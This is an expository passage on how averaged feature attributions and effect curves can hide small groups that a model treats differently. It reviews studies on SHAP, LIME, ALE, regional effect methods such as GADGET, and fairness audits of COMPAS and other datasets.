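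Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) tested this kind of average on two text classifiers in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. One classifier labelled short reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted online posts into 20 topics. The researchers explained each prediction with LIME, which varies the words in a text and fits a simple linear model to the results. LIME's own global ranking scores each word by the square root of its summed absolute attributions, which favours common words. They compared this ranking with an average over only the documents that contain the word, and with a version of LIME's ranking that lowers the score of words whose attributions are spread over many classes.

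To test each ranking, the researchers deleted words from every document in ranked order and measured how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. LIME's ranking did only slightly better than deleting random words, and both alternatives did clearly better than LIME's. Ranking by average was slightly ahead on the reviews, while the class-based ranking was ahead on the 20 topics. The researchers' explanation is that a word can be decisive for one topic and also appear in posts about others, where its low attributions lower its average. The majority again dominates the average, this time among the posts that contain the word.

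Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, got nearly the opposite result. They used Anchor, a method that looks for words that keep the prediction the same even when the rest of the text changes. On four collections of tweets and Amazon reviews, averaging over a word's occurrences performed worst of the aggregation rules. For one collection of toy reviews, it chose rare words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", whereas the square-root rule included common ones such as "it" and "the". Their own rule compares how often a word acts as an anchor with how often it appears without doing so. It scored about the same as the square-root rule, but they found its word lists more useful.

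Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from how they scored the rankings. Mor and colleagues deleted one fixed list of up to 20 words, left documents without those words unchanged, and averaged the effect over all documents. A rare word can hardly affect this score, even if it strongly influences the few documents that contain it. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from every document. A test that averages over the whole dataset tends to favor rankings that suit the majority, so a poor result on it is weak evidence against a ranking meant to reveal small groups.

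Mor and colleagues also tested single words more directly. They added "It is just a small item" to toy reviews from the spam class. "Small" was a top word for the other class, and the classifier's accuracy dropped by 60%. When they used "usual" instead, it dropped by 8%.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, came closer to testing equal weights. They trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from the records of 44,918 patients, of whom 8.8% died. They then raised the share of deaths to 50% in the background sample and among the patients whose predictions they explained. To compare the variable rankings from before and after this change, they trained new models on only the top few variables from each ranking. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher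 risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

With three variables, the AUC rose from 0.733 to 0.747, and with four, it rose from 0.756 to 0.770. With 12 or more, there was no gain. The 0.014 gain is about as large as the margin of error the researchers report for their full model, so it is weak evidence. Balancing the background alone also gave 0.747 with three variables, which suggests that reweighting the explained patients added little. Also, the researchers balanced outcome groups rather than groups the model was known to treat differently.

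Balancing both samples would have a much larger effect in the worked model. With equal numbers from A and B in each, the mean absolute attributions are 0.375 for x1, 0.40 for x2 and 1.00 for x3. The balanced background reduces the majority's influence on B's explanations, so a member of B now gets −0.125·x1, which has the right sign. But it also increases B's influence on A's explanations, so a member of A gets 0.5·x3, although x3 does nothing in that group.

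### Why a score of zero does not mean a feature is unused

A model can depend on a feature even when that feature's mean absolute attribution is exactly zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this with two features whose possible values together form a ring. They used linear programming to find a function that varies with the first feature, even though that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

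A smaller case can be checked by hand. Half of a bank's customers have a savings account. The savings value is +1 for half of these customers, whose savings rose, and −1 for the other half, whose savings fell. Customers without an account always have a savings value of 0. The bank's model outputs the savings value for customers with an account and −3 times the savings value for customers without one. Since −3 times 0 is still 0, the output equals the savings value for every real customer.

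Consider a customer whose savings rose. If SHAP reveals the savings first, it combines the +1 with the account status in each background row. Half of these combinations have an account and give +1. The other half have no account and give −3. The average output therefore moves from 0 to −1. If SHAP reveals the account first, the average stays at 0, and revealing the savings then raises it to +1. The attribution for savings is

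(−1 + 1) / 2 = 0

Customers whose savings fell also get zero, by the same calculation with the signs reversed, and so do customers without an account. Savings therefore have a mean absolute attribution of zero, although they determine every output. This happens because the model's output for an impossible customer, who has no account but whose savings rose, cancels its output for real customers inside each Shapley value. Taking absolute values afterwards can't undo that cancellation.

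Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose fixing this by shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing attributions. This keeps each feature's values but removes any link between features. The analyst then uses the shuffled table both as the background and as the set of examples to explain. In the bank's case, about a quarter of the shuffled rows have no account but a savings value of +1 or −1. The attribution for savings in these rows is −2 or +2, so the mean absolute attribution becomes about 0.5, which reveals the model's use of savings.

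The researchers prove that this works in general. A SHAP value is the difference between two weighted averages of the model's expected output, one with the feature known and the other with it unknown. The second average cannot depend on the feature, so if the difference is zero for every combination of values, the first cannot depend on it either. The hard part of the proof is showing that this is possible only if the model ignores the feature. With the original data, the difference may be zero only for combinations that occur, but the proof needs it to be zero for all of them.

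A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, suppose a feature's mean absolute attribution on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that does not use the feature matches the model with

mean squared error < d²·ε

on that distribution. The guarantee is demanding in practice. A function that always outputs 0.5 already has an error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the theorem adds nothing unless ε is below 0.0025. With 100 features, ε has to be below 0.000025. The researchers prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the error from using a finite sample.

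Shuffling can also make a feature look important when the model reacts to it only in impossible combinations of values. So although a low score is a reason to discard a feature, a high score does not prove that the feature matters for real people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure to people who already use SHAP to remove features. They do not recommend it as a first choice, since better methods exist. In the scientific papers they reviewed, researchers were cautious about removing features and mostly used the averages to choose which ones to study further. For example, one study of wastewater treatment looked more closely at the top 4 of 32 features.

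The theorem's guarantee for small scores holds only on average, so the error in a small group can still be large. The inputs in the worked model are already independent, so shuffling leaves the score of x3 at 0.2. The best function without x3 has a mean squared error of 0.4 over the whole population, but the error is zero in A and 4 in B. If B shrank to 1% of the population, the overall error would fall to 0.04 while the error in B remained 4. An analyst would have to check the error in B separately before discarding x3.

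## How can the groups be found when nobody has labelled them?

An analyst has to know that group B exists before drawing a background sample from it or checking the model's errors on it, and often nobody knows. A model may have dozens of inputs, and any of them, alone or in combination, could distinguish the people it treats differently. An analyst can search for these people using individual effect curves, because two people's curves for a feature have different shapes only if the model uses that feature differently for them.

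### A flat average made of steep curves

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, give a simple example. They simulated 1,000 cases with three independent features between −1 and 1 and the outcome

Y = 3·X1 − 6·X2 + 12·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Raising X2 by one unit lowers the outcome by 6 in half of the cases and raises it by 6 in the other half. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and plotted its partial dependence curve for X2. The curve is almost flat, although the individual curves behind it are steep. For X1, which has the same effect in every case, all the individual curves rise and the average describes them well.

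If a feature doesn't interact with any others, the model's output is the sum of a part that depends only on that feature and a part that depends on everything else. Everyone's curve for that feature then has the same shape, shifted up or down by their other features, so the average curve has that shape too. If the feature interacts with others, the shape varies from person to person and one average curve cannot match them all, a mismatch researchers call aggregation bias.

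Much of the research on the problem uses a public dataset of hourly rentals from the Capital Bikeshare scheme in 2011 and 2012. On working days, predicted rentals peak at the morning and evening commute. On days off, they have one broad peak around midday. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents CALM, a type of model that keeps a separate curve for each kind of day. In its bike model, the hour from 8 am adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Over a week with five working days and two days off, the average is about +141, which is roughly 100 too low for a working day and has the wrong sign for a day off.

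Plotting every individual curve, as Molnar and colleagues recommend, shows that the shapes differ but not which other feature is responsible. A heatmap of two features can show which feature it is, but ten features make 45 pairs to look through. Heatmaps are also hard to read. In an online study of the bike data, 25 participants answered 54% of questions correctly from CALM's separate curves, compared with 34% from a rival model's main curve and heatmaps. All participants saw the two sets of plots in the same order, so practice may explain some of the gap.

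### Splitting the data until the curves agree

Regional effect methods automate the search for the responsible feature. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, use the following procedure for one feature of interest:

1. Draw every person's individual curve over a grid of values, for example 20 of them.
2. Centre each curve by subtracting its own average, so that only differences in shape remain.
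3. Measure how far the centred curves lie from their average curve.
4. Try every threshold on every other feature as a way to divide the people in two, and keep the division that leaves the least spread within the two parts.
5. Repeat the search inside each part.
6. Stop when the tree reaches a set depth, when a part would become too small, or when the next split would gain too little.

Write c_i(u) for person i's centred curve at grid value u, and m(u) for the average of these curves in a region. The quantity that the method minimises is

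spread of a region = Σ_u Σ_i [ c_i(u) − m(u) ]²

with the sums running over the grid values and the people in the region. At each step, the chosen split has the smallest total of the left part's spread and the right part's spread. A score between 0 and 1 then describes the whole tree:

share of spread removed = 1 − (total spread in the final regions) / (spread in the whole population)

A score of 1 means that everyone in a region has a curve of the same shape.

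In the worked model, the centred curve for x1 goes from −1 to +1 for a member of A and from +0.5 to −0.5 for a member of B. The average curve goes from −0.85 to +0.85. With 90 people from A and 10 from B, the spread at each of the two values of x1 is

90 × 0.15² + 10 × 1.35² = 20.25

and the total is 40.5. Dividing people by x2 or x3 does not help, because neither changes the effect of x1. Dividing them by group reduces the spread to zero, so the share removed is 100%. The two regional curves have the correct slopes of 1 and −0.5, and nobody had to suspect in advance that B was different.

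In a simulation with 500 cases, Herbinger and colleagues gave one feature four different slopes, depending on the values of two others. REPID picked out both features and removed 97.5% of the spread. On real data, a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, it removed only 64%, by dividing the passengers by sex, class, fare and port of embarkation. The average curve for age falls until about 20 and then flattens. Among men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival drops steeply from infancy until somewhere between 20 and 30. Among women who paid a high fare or travelled in the better classes, it stays high at every age.

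REPID handles one feature at a time and may produce different regions for each. GADGET, from the 2023 paper by Herbinger and colleagues on decomposing global effects, sums the spread across several features and grows a single tree for all of them. It also accepts other kinds of individual effects, including SHAP values and the changes that make up an accumulated local effects (ALE) curve.

ALE sorts examples into narrow intervals by their value of the feature. It moves each example's value only from one edge of its interval to the other, averages the resulting changes in the prediction within each interval, and adds up these averages from left to right to form a curve. A partial dependence curve for temperature includes predictions for January days at midsummer temperatures, whereas ALE keeps each day close to its real temperature. When GADGET uses ALE, it measures the spread of the changes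 within each interval. A vertical shift does not affect these changes, so GADGET does not need to centre anything.

On the bike data, one GADGET split, between working days and days off, removed 88% of the spread in the effects of hour and working day. The researchers had restricted the search to those two features because a permutation test found no sign of interactions among the other features. When they added temperature because they thought it might matter, the tree also split the working days by temperature, which removed a further 15% of the spread for hour. Filtering features before the search can therefore exclude a useful split.

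### Clustering the curves first

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) works in the opposite order. It first clusters people whose curves have similar slopes, without using their other features. It then fits a decision tree with a single split to find the feature and threshold that best separate each cluster's members from everyone else. That split becomes the cluster's description, such as "temperature above 20 degrees". Because Britton found no good way to choose the number of clusters in advance, the last step merges clusters whose descriptions use the same feature and direction and nearly the same threshold.

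Molnar and colleagues list this kind of clustering among the remedies for a flat average, but Herbinger and colleagues argue in the REPID paper that it can mislead. The result depends on the number of clusters, and the clusters' descriptions can overlap because each comes from its own tree. In their 500-case simulation, VINE separated the curves sensibly when they asked for two clusters. When they asked for five, merging left three, two of which contained curves of clearly different shapes. Averaging within either of those two clusters hides the differences, as the global average does.

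This is a good argument against relying on VINE's descriptions, but clustering itself has an advantage when the group is small or hard to describe. In the worked model, the curves for x1 have only two shapes, so clustering would separate A from B even if B had three members. With a real model, the curves are less uniform, and a cluster of three could easily be noise. Clustering can also find groups that depend on two features jointly, which trees can miss. Suppose x1 raises the output when two yes-or-no features agree and lowers it by the same amount when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, splitting people by either feature alone leaves both shapes equally common in each half. The spread does not change, so a tree-building method that considers only one split at a time stops immediately. Clustering would separate the two shapes, although no single split could describe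 the resulting groups.

Researchers still use clustering to form regions. R-LOCO, the method in *Regional Explanations* (2026), clusters examples by how much each feature matters for them. It then scores a feature in each region by how much the error rises without that feature. The paper describes selecting and refining the regions as a key challenge.

### Deciding which curves need splitting

An easier first step is to show the spread next to the average. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) adds the standard deviation of the individual effects to an ALE curve. In its example, from Goldstein and colleagues, a feature's slope is +5 in half of the cases and −5 in the rest. The ALE curve is flat, but the standard deviation of 5 shows that the feature matters.

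RHALE also chooses the intervals automatically. Standard ALE uses intervals of equal width. In this example, with 100 cases and 20 intervals, each average is computed from about five cases and is far from the true value. RHALE uses wide intervals where the effect is steady and narrow ones where it changes quickly, and typically requires each to contain at least a twentieth of the data. Here it used a single interval and recovered both the average of zero and the standard deviation of 5.

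In the worked model, the effect of x3 has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, a clear warning that the effect varies across examples. The effect of x1 has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 0.40 to 1.30. This band suggests that x1 raises the output for everyone, but the effect in B is −0.5. RHALE's plots also show the full distribution of effects in each interval, which is more informative than the band when a group is small. B would appear there as a small bump well below the rest.

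*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) combines these ideas in a Python package that works with partial dependence, ALE, RHALE and SHAP. For each feature, the package reports how much the average curve changes the prediction and how widely the individual effects vary around that curve, both in the units of the output. It also reports the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the curves together reproduce.

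For a neural network trained on the bike data, one curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of that variance. The hour of day has the largest average effect and the largest spread. Effector split its curve into working days and days off, then split the days off by temperature and the working days by year, since the scheme grew between 2011 and 2012. This reduced the spread for hour from 96 rentals to 55. With the temperature curve also split, the curves reproduce 90.2% of the variance.

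An interaction between two features increases the spread for both, so Effector keeps a split only if it adds to what the other curves reproduce, by at least one percentage point in this example. It rejected a split of the curve for working day, which would have added 5.5 points by itself, because the split for hour had already accounted for the interaction between the two features.

A threshold like this can exclude a very small group. In the worked model, one curve per input reproduces 62% of the variance, and separate curves for A and B reproduce all of it. If B made up only 0.1% of the population, one curve per input would reproduce more than 99%, so the figure would no longer be a useful warning. Separate curves would add only about half a percentage point, and Effector would reject them.

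### Simulations in which the groups are known

Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on simulated data with groups they had defined themselves. One simulation had 1,000 cases and nested interactions. On one side of a threshold, the slope of the first feature was 1 or 4, depending on a second condition. On the other side it was −1, −3 or −5, depending on up to two further conditions. A perfect tree would end with five regions, one for each slope. They repeated the experiment 30 times with XGBoost, which builds a model from many small decision trees, and compared four kinds of individual effect.

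| Individual effects | Runs with a second level of splits | Median number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | 93% | 7 |
| Partial dependence | 90% | 5 |
| SHAP, recalculated after each split | 87% | 5 |
| SHAP, calculated once | 10% | 2 |

All four versions found the correct first split in every run. The version that calculated SHAP values only once, at the start, usually stopped after that split and left groups with different slopes together. With a random forest in place of XGBoost, it made a second-level split in 3% of runs on one side and 13% on the other, compared with 63% to 90% for the other three versions.

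This happens because Shapley values share each interaction equally among its features, so each feature gets half of a two-way interaction and a third of a three-way one. The method squares distances, so these interactions add only a quarter and a ninth as much to the spread as they would with partial dependence. After the first split, one of the conditions is the same for everyone in a region, so recalculating the Shapley values there turns a three-way interaction into a two-way one, which is easier to detect.

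Recalculating also draws the background from inside each region, so in the worked model it would correct the sign of the attributions for x1 in B. But it requires more computation, and SHAP is already the slowest of these methods. Gkolemis and colleagues report that SHAP takes 10 to 100 times as long as the others in Effector.

Another simulation varied the correlation between X1 and X3 from 0 to 0.9. The effect of X1 was +3 or −3 depending on the sign of X3. At correlations up to 0.7, all versions of GADGET split on X3 first in every run. At 0.9, with a neural network, the ALE version still split on X3 first in all 30 runs and the SHAP version in 97%, but the partial dependence version did so in only 70%. In its remaining runs, it split first on X1, the other feature in the interaction.

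At a correlation of 0.9, hardly any cases combine a high X1 with a low X3. Partial dependence includes predictions for such combinations anyway, and a neural network's predictions there can be erratic because its training data had few or no similar cases. With a statistical model that already contained the correct interaction, partial dependence was right in 97% of runs. The network's test error did not reveal the problem, since it was lower at 0.9 than at any weaker correlation.

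This result qualifies a proof in the REPID paper that correlations between the feature of interest and the others do not affect the splitting. The proof shows that the formula for the spread has no term for these correlations, but the model can still produce unreliable curves. ALE is safer with strongly correlated features but tends to split too much, producing as many as 15 regions instead of five with XGBoost in the nested simulation.

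### How small a group can the search find?

We can learn little from these simulations about groups as small as B. Each group in the correlation test contains half of the cases, and the smallest region in the nested test contains an eighth, or about 125 of the 1,000. Herbinger and colleagues write that GADGET works well if the interactions are "not overly local", so it is unclear how it performs when a model behaves differently for only a few people.

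GADGET cannot isolate a group smaller than its minimum region size, which in both simulations was 40 cases, or 4% of the data. If B had 30 members out of 1,000, a split by group would be impossible. If an age threshold defined B instead of a label, the smallest allowed region would contain those 30 people and 10 from A. The average effect of x1 there would be −0.125, a quarter of its true size in B. Another GADGET simulation kept the minimum at 40 with 300 cases, which would exclude any group below 13%. An analyst who wants to find small groups should set the minimum as a number of people large enough to give a stable average, then check what share of the data it represents.

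Even above the minimum, the search favours large groups. If a share p of people have an effect that differs by g from everyone else's, the spread per person is p·(1 − p)·g². For x1 in the worked model, this is

0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5² = 0.2025

An interaction that divides the population in half would add just as much spread with a gap of 0.9. If B made up 1% of the population, a gap of 0.3 between two equal halves would match it. The tree splits first on whatever removes the most spread, so majority dominance affects the search for groups as well as the averages.

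The stopping rule can then end the search too early. GADGET and REPID continue only if a split removes at least a set fraction of the spread that the previous split removed. Suppose the worked model had another yes-or-no input that raises the effect of x1 by 1 for half of all people and lowers it by 1 for the rest. The tree for x1 would split on this input first, removing a spread of 1 per person. Separating B within either half would remove only about 0.1. If the set fraction were 20%, as in the correlation test, the search would stop before finding B.

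REPID's 500-case example nearly illustrates this problem. The first split removed 83.5% of the spread, and the two splits below it removed 7.4% and 6.6%. The later simulations used a required fraction of 15%, which would have prevented both smaller splits. Lowering the fraction can let the tree find small groups, but it also lets the tree split on noise.

A newer criterion also weights groups by size. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) searches for regions where different explanation methods agree. In one of its examples, the model contains the term 3·X1·X2, where X2 is −1 or +1 with equal chance. A method that uses X1 alone gives it an effect of zero, while one that accounts for X2 gives +3 or −3. The methods agree once the data are split by X2. For x1 in the worked model, the two corresponding methods give 0.85·x1 and s·x1, and their average squared disagreement is again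 0.2025. With independent features, this version of the search therefore gives B no more weight than GADGET does.

Decision trees can also change when the data change slightly. The CALM researchers tested this by refitting their model on five overlapping portions of each of 24 datasets. For 71% of the 376 features, all five fits produced the same tree structure. That figure overstates how reliably the method finds groups, because "no split" counts as a structure and CALM only considers splitting features whose spread is at or above the median. Many of the agreements must therefore come from features it never tried to split. The median rule can also miss small groups, since a feature that matters only to a few people has a small average spread and may never get a tree.

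## What do fairness audits find when attributions are split by group?

A fairness audit checks whether a model treats people differently by race, sex, age or another protected trait. Auditors know these traits in advance, so they don't have to discover them from effect curves. Most audits compare outcomes or error rates between groups, while splitting attributions by group shows whether the model relies on different features for different groups.

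In a hypothetical example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, schools steer bright students towards finance if they belong to the majority and towards mathematics if they belong to a minority. A model that uses studying finance as a sign of talent will identify most bright students, because the majority is large, but it will miss the bright students in the minority. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, start from this example and search for similar cases in real data.

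### Searching combinations of protected traits

For a feature j and a group g, the main version of their measure is

feature importance disparity = | mean of a_j(i) over the people in g − mean of a_j(i) over everyone |

Both means are signed. A large disparity shows that the feature pushes the model's output up or down much more in the group than in the population.

An auditor who calculates this separately for women, men and each ethnic group might miss groups defined by a combination of traits. Suppose a company promotes 40% of white men and of non-white women, but 20% of white women and of non-white men. If the four groups are equally large, the promotion rate is 30% for men, women, white employees and non-white employees, so an audit of one trait at a time finds no difference.

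Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. A group definition can require a yes-or-no trait, exclude it or ignore it, so 16 such traits allow about 43 million definitions. One of the study's datasets has 16 protected columns. Chang and colleagues also allow groups defined by a weighted sum of traits, where a person belongs to the group if their sum is above zero. These groups can depend on age in years as well as on yes-or-no traits.

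Their algorithm searches these groups without listing them. It needs a limit on group size, because otherwise the most extreme average would usually come from a handful of people. For one feature and one size range, such as 5% to 10% of the data, the search is a game between two players, both of them parts of the algorithm:

1. The first player proposes the group with the highest total attribution, after subtracting a charge for every member.
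2. If the group is too large, the second player raises the charge. If it is too small, the second player lowers the charge, and can turn it into a bonus.
3. The two repeat these steps until neither can gain much by changing its choice.

With a penalty of 0.3 per person, for example, adding a set of people to the group is worthwhile only if their average attribution is above 0.3. The researchers run the game once for the highest attributions and once for the lowest.

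They prove that the game gets as close as desired to the best possible result if the first player always finds the best group for the current charge. In practice they approximate that step with a linear regression on the protected traits, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. The proof is also about a mixture of groups, while they report the best single group found during the game. The search took a few seconds for most features and about half an hour for the slowest on the larger datasets.

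### The largest disparities

The study uses four public datasets:

| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 395 | Final mathematics grade at a Portuguese school |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending within two years, or the defendant's COMPAS score |
| Bank | 30,488 | Whether a customer opens an account after a marketing call |
| Folktables | 50,008 | Whether a person in Michigan earns over $50,000 a year |

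COMPAS is a commercial product that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. The researchers predict both reoffending and the COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, so the four datasets give five prediction tasks.

The researchers measured feature importance in four ways. They used SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions of random forests. For a logistic regression on one COMPAS task, they used gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in a feature would change the output. The fourth measure was the feature's weight in a linear regression, fitted once to everyone and once to the group. The algorithm chose groups on one part of each dataset, and the researchers calculated the reported values on the rest, which was half of the Student data and a fifth of each of the other datasets.

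In all 16 combinations of task and measure, the search found a group with a clearly different value. These are some of the largest:

| Task | Measure | Feature | Everyone | Group | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score | SHAP | Age | 0.06 | 2.35 | 7% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | SHAP | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Gradient | Arrest without charge | 0.09 | 0.02 | 5% |
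| Folktables | SHAP | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% |
| Student | Regression weight | Father works from home | 21.7 | −4.0 | 3% |

In the first row, age adds 2.35 points to the average group member's predicted COMPAS score but only 0.06 to the average defendant's. Being Black and being Asian-American have the largest weights in this group's definition. In the last row, having a father who works from home goes with a higher grade among students in general but a lower one in a group defined mainly by alcohol use and health.

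Disparities of this size were concentrated in a few features, so following them up is practical. Defining groups by a combination of traits revealed larger disparities in about half of the cases. In the rest, a group defined by a single trait showed a similar disparity.

The Student result is the only sign reversal in the table and the weakest evidence. Three per cent of the held-out half is about six students, too few to determine the weights of more than 30 features. A small penalty in the formula forces a unique answer, but other answers would fit the data almost as well. Even the weight for all students is implausibly large for an effect of a father's job, given that Portuguese schools grade from 0 to 20. The published formula has no constant term, so the weights for job categories may also be absorbing the average grade. Chang and colleagues report that the regression measure carried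 over less reliably to held-out data because its weights are unstable in small groups.

The SHAP results are more stable but harder to interpret. A SHAP value also reflects how far a person's value is from the average, so if the model adds points for youth in the same way for everybody, any group of young people will have a high mean attribution for age. Age is one of the protected traits in the COMPAS data, so the search can select groups by age. In a check that used LIME, the groups with the largest disparity for age were defined mainly by being young and not Asian. The rise from 0.06 to 2.35 could therefore largely reflect the ages of the group's members. The researchers acknowledge that a link between the feature and the traits that define the group can produce part of a disparity.

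A search using the same signed means would miss group B in the worked model. The mean attribution for each of the three ordinary inputs is zero both in B and in the whole population, so the search would find no disparity, although the model uses two of these inputs very differently in B. If x1 were itself a protected trait, the search could instead select people with x1 = +1. Their mean attribution for x1 is 0.85, compared with zero for everyone, but only because the group was chosen by its x1 value.

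Some of the most striking ratios also arise because the overall mean is near zero. In the Folktables data, Chang and colleagues found a group for which age was 225 times as important as in the whole population, as measured by LIME. The population mean was only about 0.0007 in absolute value, so almost any group with a consistent effect would give a large ratio.

The researchers confirmed the problem with simulated data. They generated 4,000 people and an outcome that depended on three features, including x2, with the same weights for everyone. The search found only small disparities, the largest being 0.13, which suggests it doesn't readily raise false alarms. They then multiplied the weight of x2 by 50 for older Hispanic people, about 13% of the population. The largest disparities were 27.1 for being Hispanic and 10.6 for age, while the disparity for x2, the feature whose effect had changed,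 was only 1.8. Everyone's x2 is around 100, so the new weight raises the outcome of everyone in the group, and SHAP attributes much of that rise to the traits that define the group. The search did find roughly the right people, since the group with the top disparity included 64% of the older Hispanic people, but an auditor who looked only at the feature with the largest disparity would have misunderstood what had changed.

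The algorithm works with any score that can be added up over people, so an auditor could run it on absolute attributions instead. In the worked model, the mean for x3 would then be 1.1 in B and 0.2 overall, and the search would find the group. However, the search still couldn't distinguish a group with a different rule from a group with unusual values, because people far from the average have large attributions under any rule. Regression weights avoid this problem, and in the worked model the weight on x1 would go from 0.85 to −0.5, but estimating them requires far more than six people.

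The gradient result has a simpler explanation in the formula for logistic regression, which gives each feature the same weight for everyone. The gradient of the predicted probability p with respect to a feature is that weight times p·(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. A past arrest without charge has a smaller effect in the group, which consists largely of Native American men, because the model's predictions there are closer to 0 or 1. The difference is real on the scale of probabilities, but it doesn't come from a separate rule for these men.

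### Whether the groups are treated unfairly

Chang and colleagues say that a disparity in importance is not by itself evidence of unfairness. Common definitions of fairness conflict with one another, and none of them involves the importance of a particular feature. The researchers present the search as a way to find groups that deserve a closer look.

In their case study of a random forest that predicts reoffending, the number of prior offences was substantially more important for a group that made up about 9% of the training data and consisted largely of Native American and African-American men. The model's accuracy in this group was about 1% lower than overall, and its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it predicted would reoffend, was about 1% higher.

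The researchers then trained a separate model for the group. This cut the group's false positive rate by 7.5%, raised its accuracy by 7%, and more than halved the disparity in importance. Removing the number of prior offences from the original model moderately reduced the unfairness but noticeably worsened the predictions. The researchers also raise the question of whether the police treat these men differently and so give them longer records for the same behaviour, which no change to the model can answer.

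The case supports looking at attributions, because a 1% difference in error rates would hardly have prompted anyone to train a separate model. But it covers only one group, chosen as an illustration. If the researchers measured the improvement on a held-out fifth of the COMPAS data, or 1,234 people, the group had about 111 members and the gain in accuracy means about eight more of them were classified correctly.

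For most of the other groups, the study compares error rates without changing the model. In the 4% group with the large disparity in the importance of age, the model predicted reoffending 37 percentage points more often than in the whole population. The false positive rate was 40 points higher, and the true positive rate (the share of reoffenders whom the model identified) was 26 points higher. In the Folktables group with a large disparity in the importance of education, the model predicted a high income 17 points more often, which would help the group if a lender used the prediction. Large disparities in importance came with large differences in treatment, but these did not always harm the group.

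The researchers also ran the search in reverse, with weaker results. They used an existing algorithm to find the groups with the most unusual false positive rates, then calculated the importance disparities in those groups. Age again had the largest SHAP disparity for reoffending, but it was 0.06, compared with 0.4 in the group that their own search had found. The two kinds of audit therefore find different groups. A comparison with arbitrary groups of the same size would show how unusual these differences are, since error rates vary a lot among small groups.

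### Average effects of ethnicity and gender in COMPAS

Herbinger and colleagues studied COMPAS with GADGET, their method of splitting the data until the individual effect curves agree. They trained a model on records of 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants to predict whether COMPAS rated each person's risk of violent reoffending as high or low. The model's inputs were age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. Since this model only imitates COMPAS, the results do not show how the commercial product works internally.

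With everything else unchanged, the predicted risk was on average slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and slightly higher for women than for men. The individual effects varied widely, so these small averages can hide how much race and sex matter for some defendants. GADGET split the defendants into four regions, first by age and then by number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the spread in the effects.

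| | Fewer prior crimes | More prior crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Younger than about 32 | Larger differences | Small differences |
| Older than about 32 | Small differences | Larger differences |

The table shows how much the predicted risk differs by ethnicity and by gender. The differences are small for young defendants with long records and older ones with short records, and larger for everyone else, probably because age and record agree in the first two regions. Both indicate a high risk for a young person with many prior crimes and a low risk for an older person with few, so ethnicity or gender can hardly change the rating. In the other two regions, age and record point in opposite directions, so ethnicity or gender can decide a close case.

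Averaging dilutes the effect of ethnicity here rather than cancelling it. The average understates the effect on defendants whose ratings are easiest to change, because it also includes the many whose ratings are hardly in doubt. An auditor who saw only the average curves could conclude that the model nearly ignores ethnicity.

The regional curves change a person's ethnicity but keep the number of prior crimes fixed. If the police record more offences for one group, part of the difference in predicted risk comes from the number of recorded crimes, and the curves for ethnicity will not include that part.

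### Attributing the gap between groups

An auditor can start from the difference in outcomes between groups and divide it among the features, instead of asking what the model relies on in each group. The simplest such difference is the demographic parity gap, the average output for one group minus the average output for the other. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, introduced a way to divide such differences using Shapley values.

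They multiply each person's output by a constant that is positive for one group and negative for the other, with a size that corrects for how common the group is. They then calculate Shapley values for this new quantity and average them over everyone. The result is equivalent to

contribution of j to the gap = mean of a_j in group 1 − mean of a_j in group 2

These contributions add up exactly to the gap between the groups' average outputs. Each person's attributions sum to the model's output for that person minus a base value that is the same for everyone, so subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the base value.

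The method includes effects that pass through other features. If a model uses only the number of prior crimes, and one group has longer records, the method attributes the whole gap between the groups to prior crimes. The auditor must still decide whether the longer records are a legitimate reason for the gap or a result of unequal policing.

Begley and colleagues tested the method on income predictions from the Adult census data. They retrained a model so that its output no longer depended on sex. The attribution for sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the original and retrained models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people. The contributions of marital status and relationship, which are closely linked to sex, had grown. The sum of the contributions showed that the gap remained, whereas a ranking of features would have suggested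 that it was gone.

The method in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) can give sex a nonzero score in such a case. It replaces the model's output for a partly known person with the average outcome of real people who resemble that person on the known features. It therefore needs no access to the model and never evaluates impossible combinations of values. Mase, Owen and Seiler used it on the COMPAS data to estimate how far race helped or harmed each defendant, even if race was not an input. However, the score describes a pattern in the outcomes, not the mechanism that produced it. If a model uses only prior crimes, race can still receive credit because it is correlated with them.

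### Opposite contributions inside a small gap

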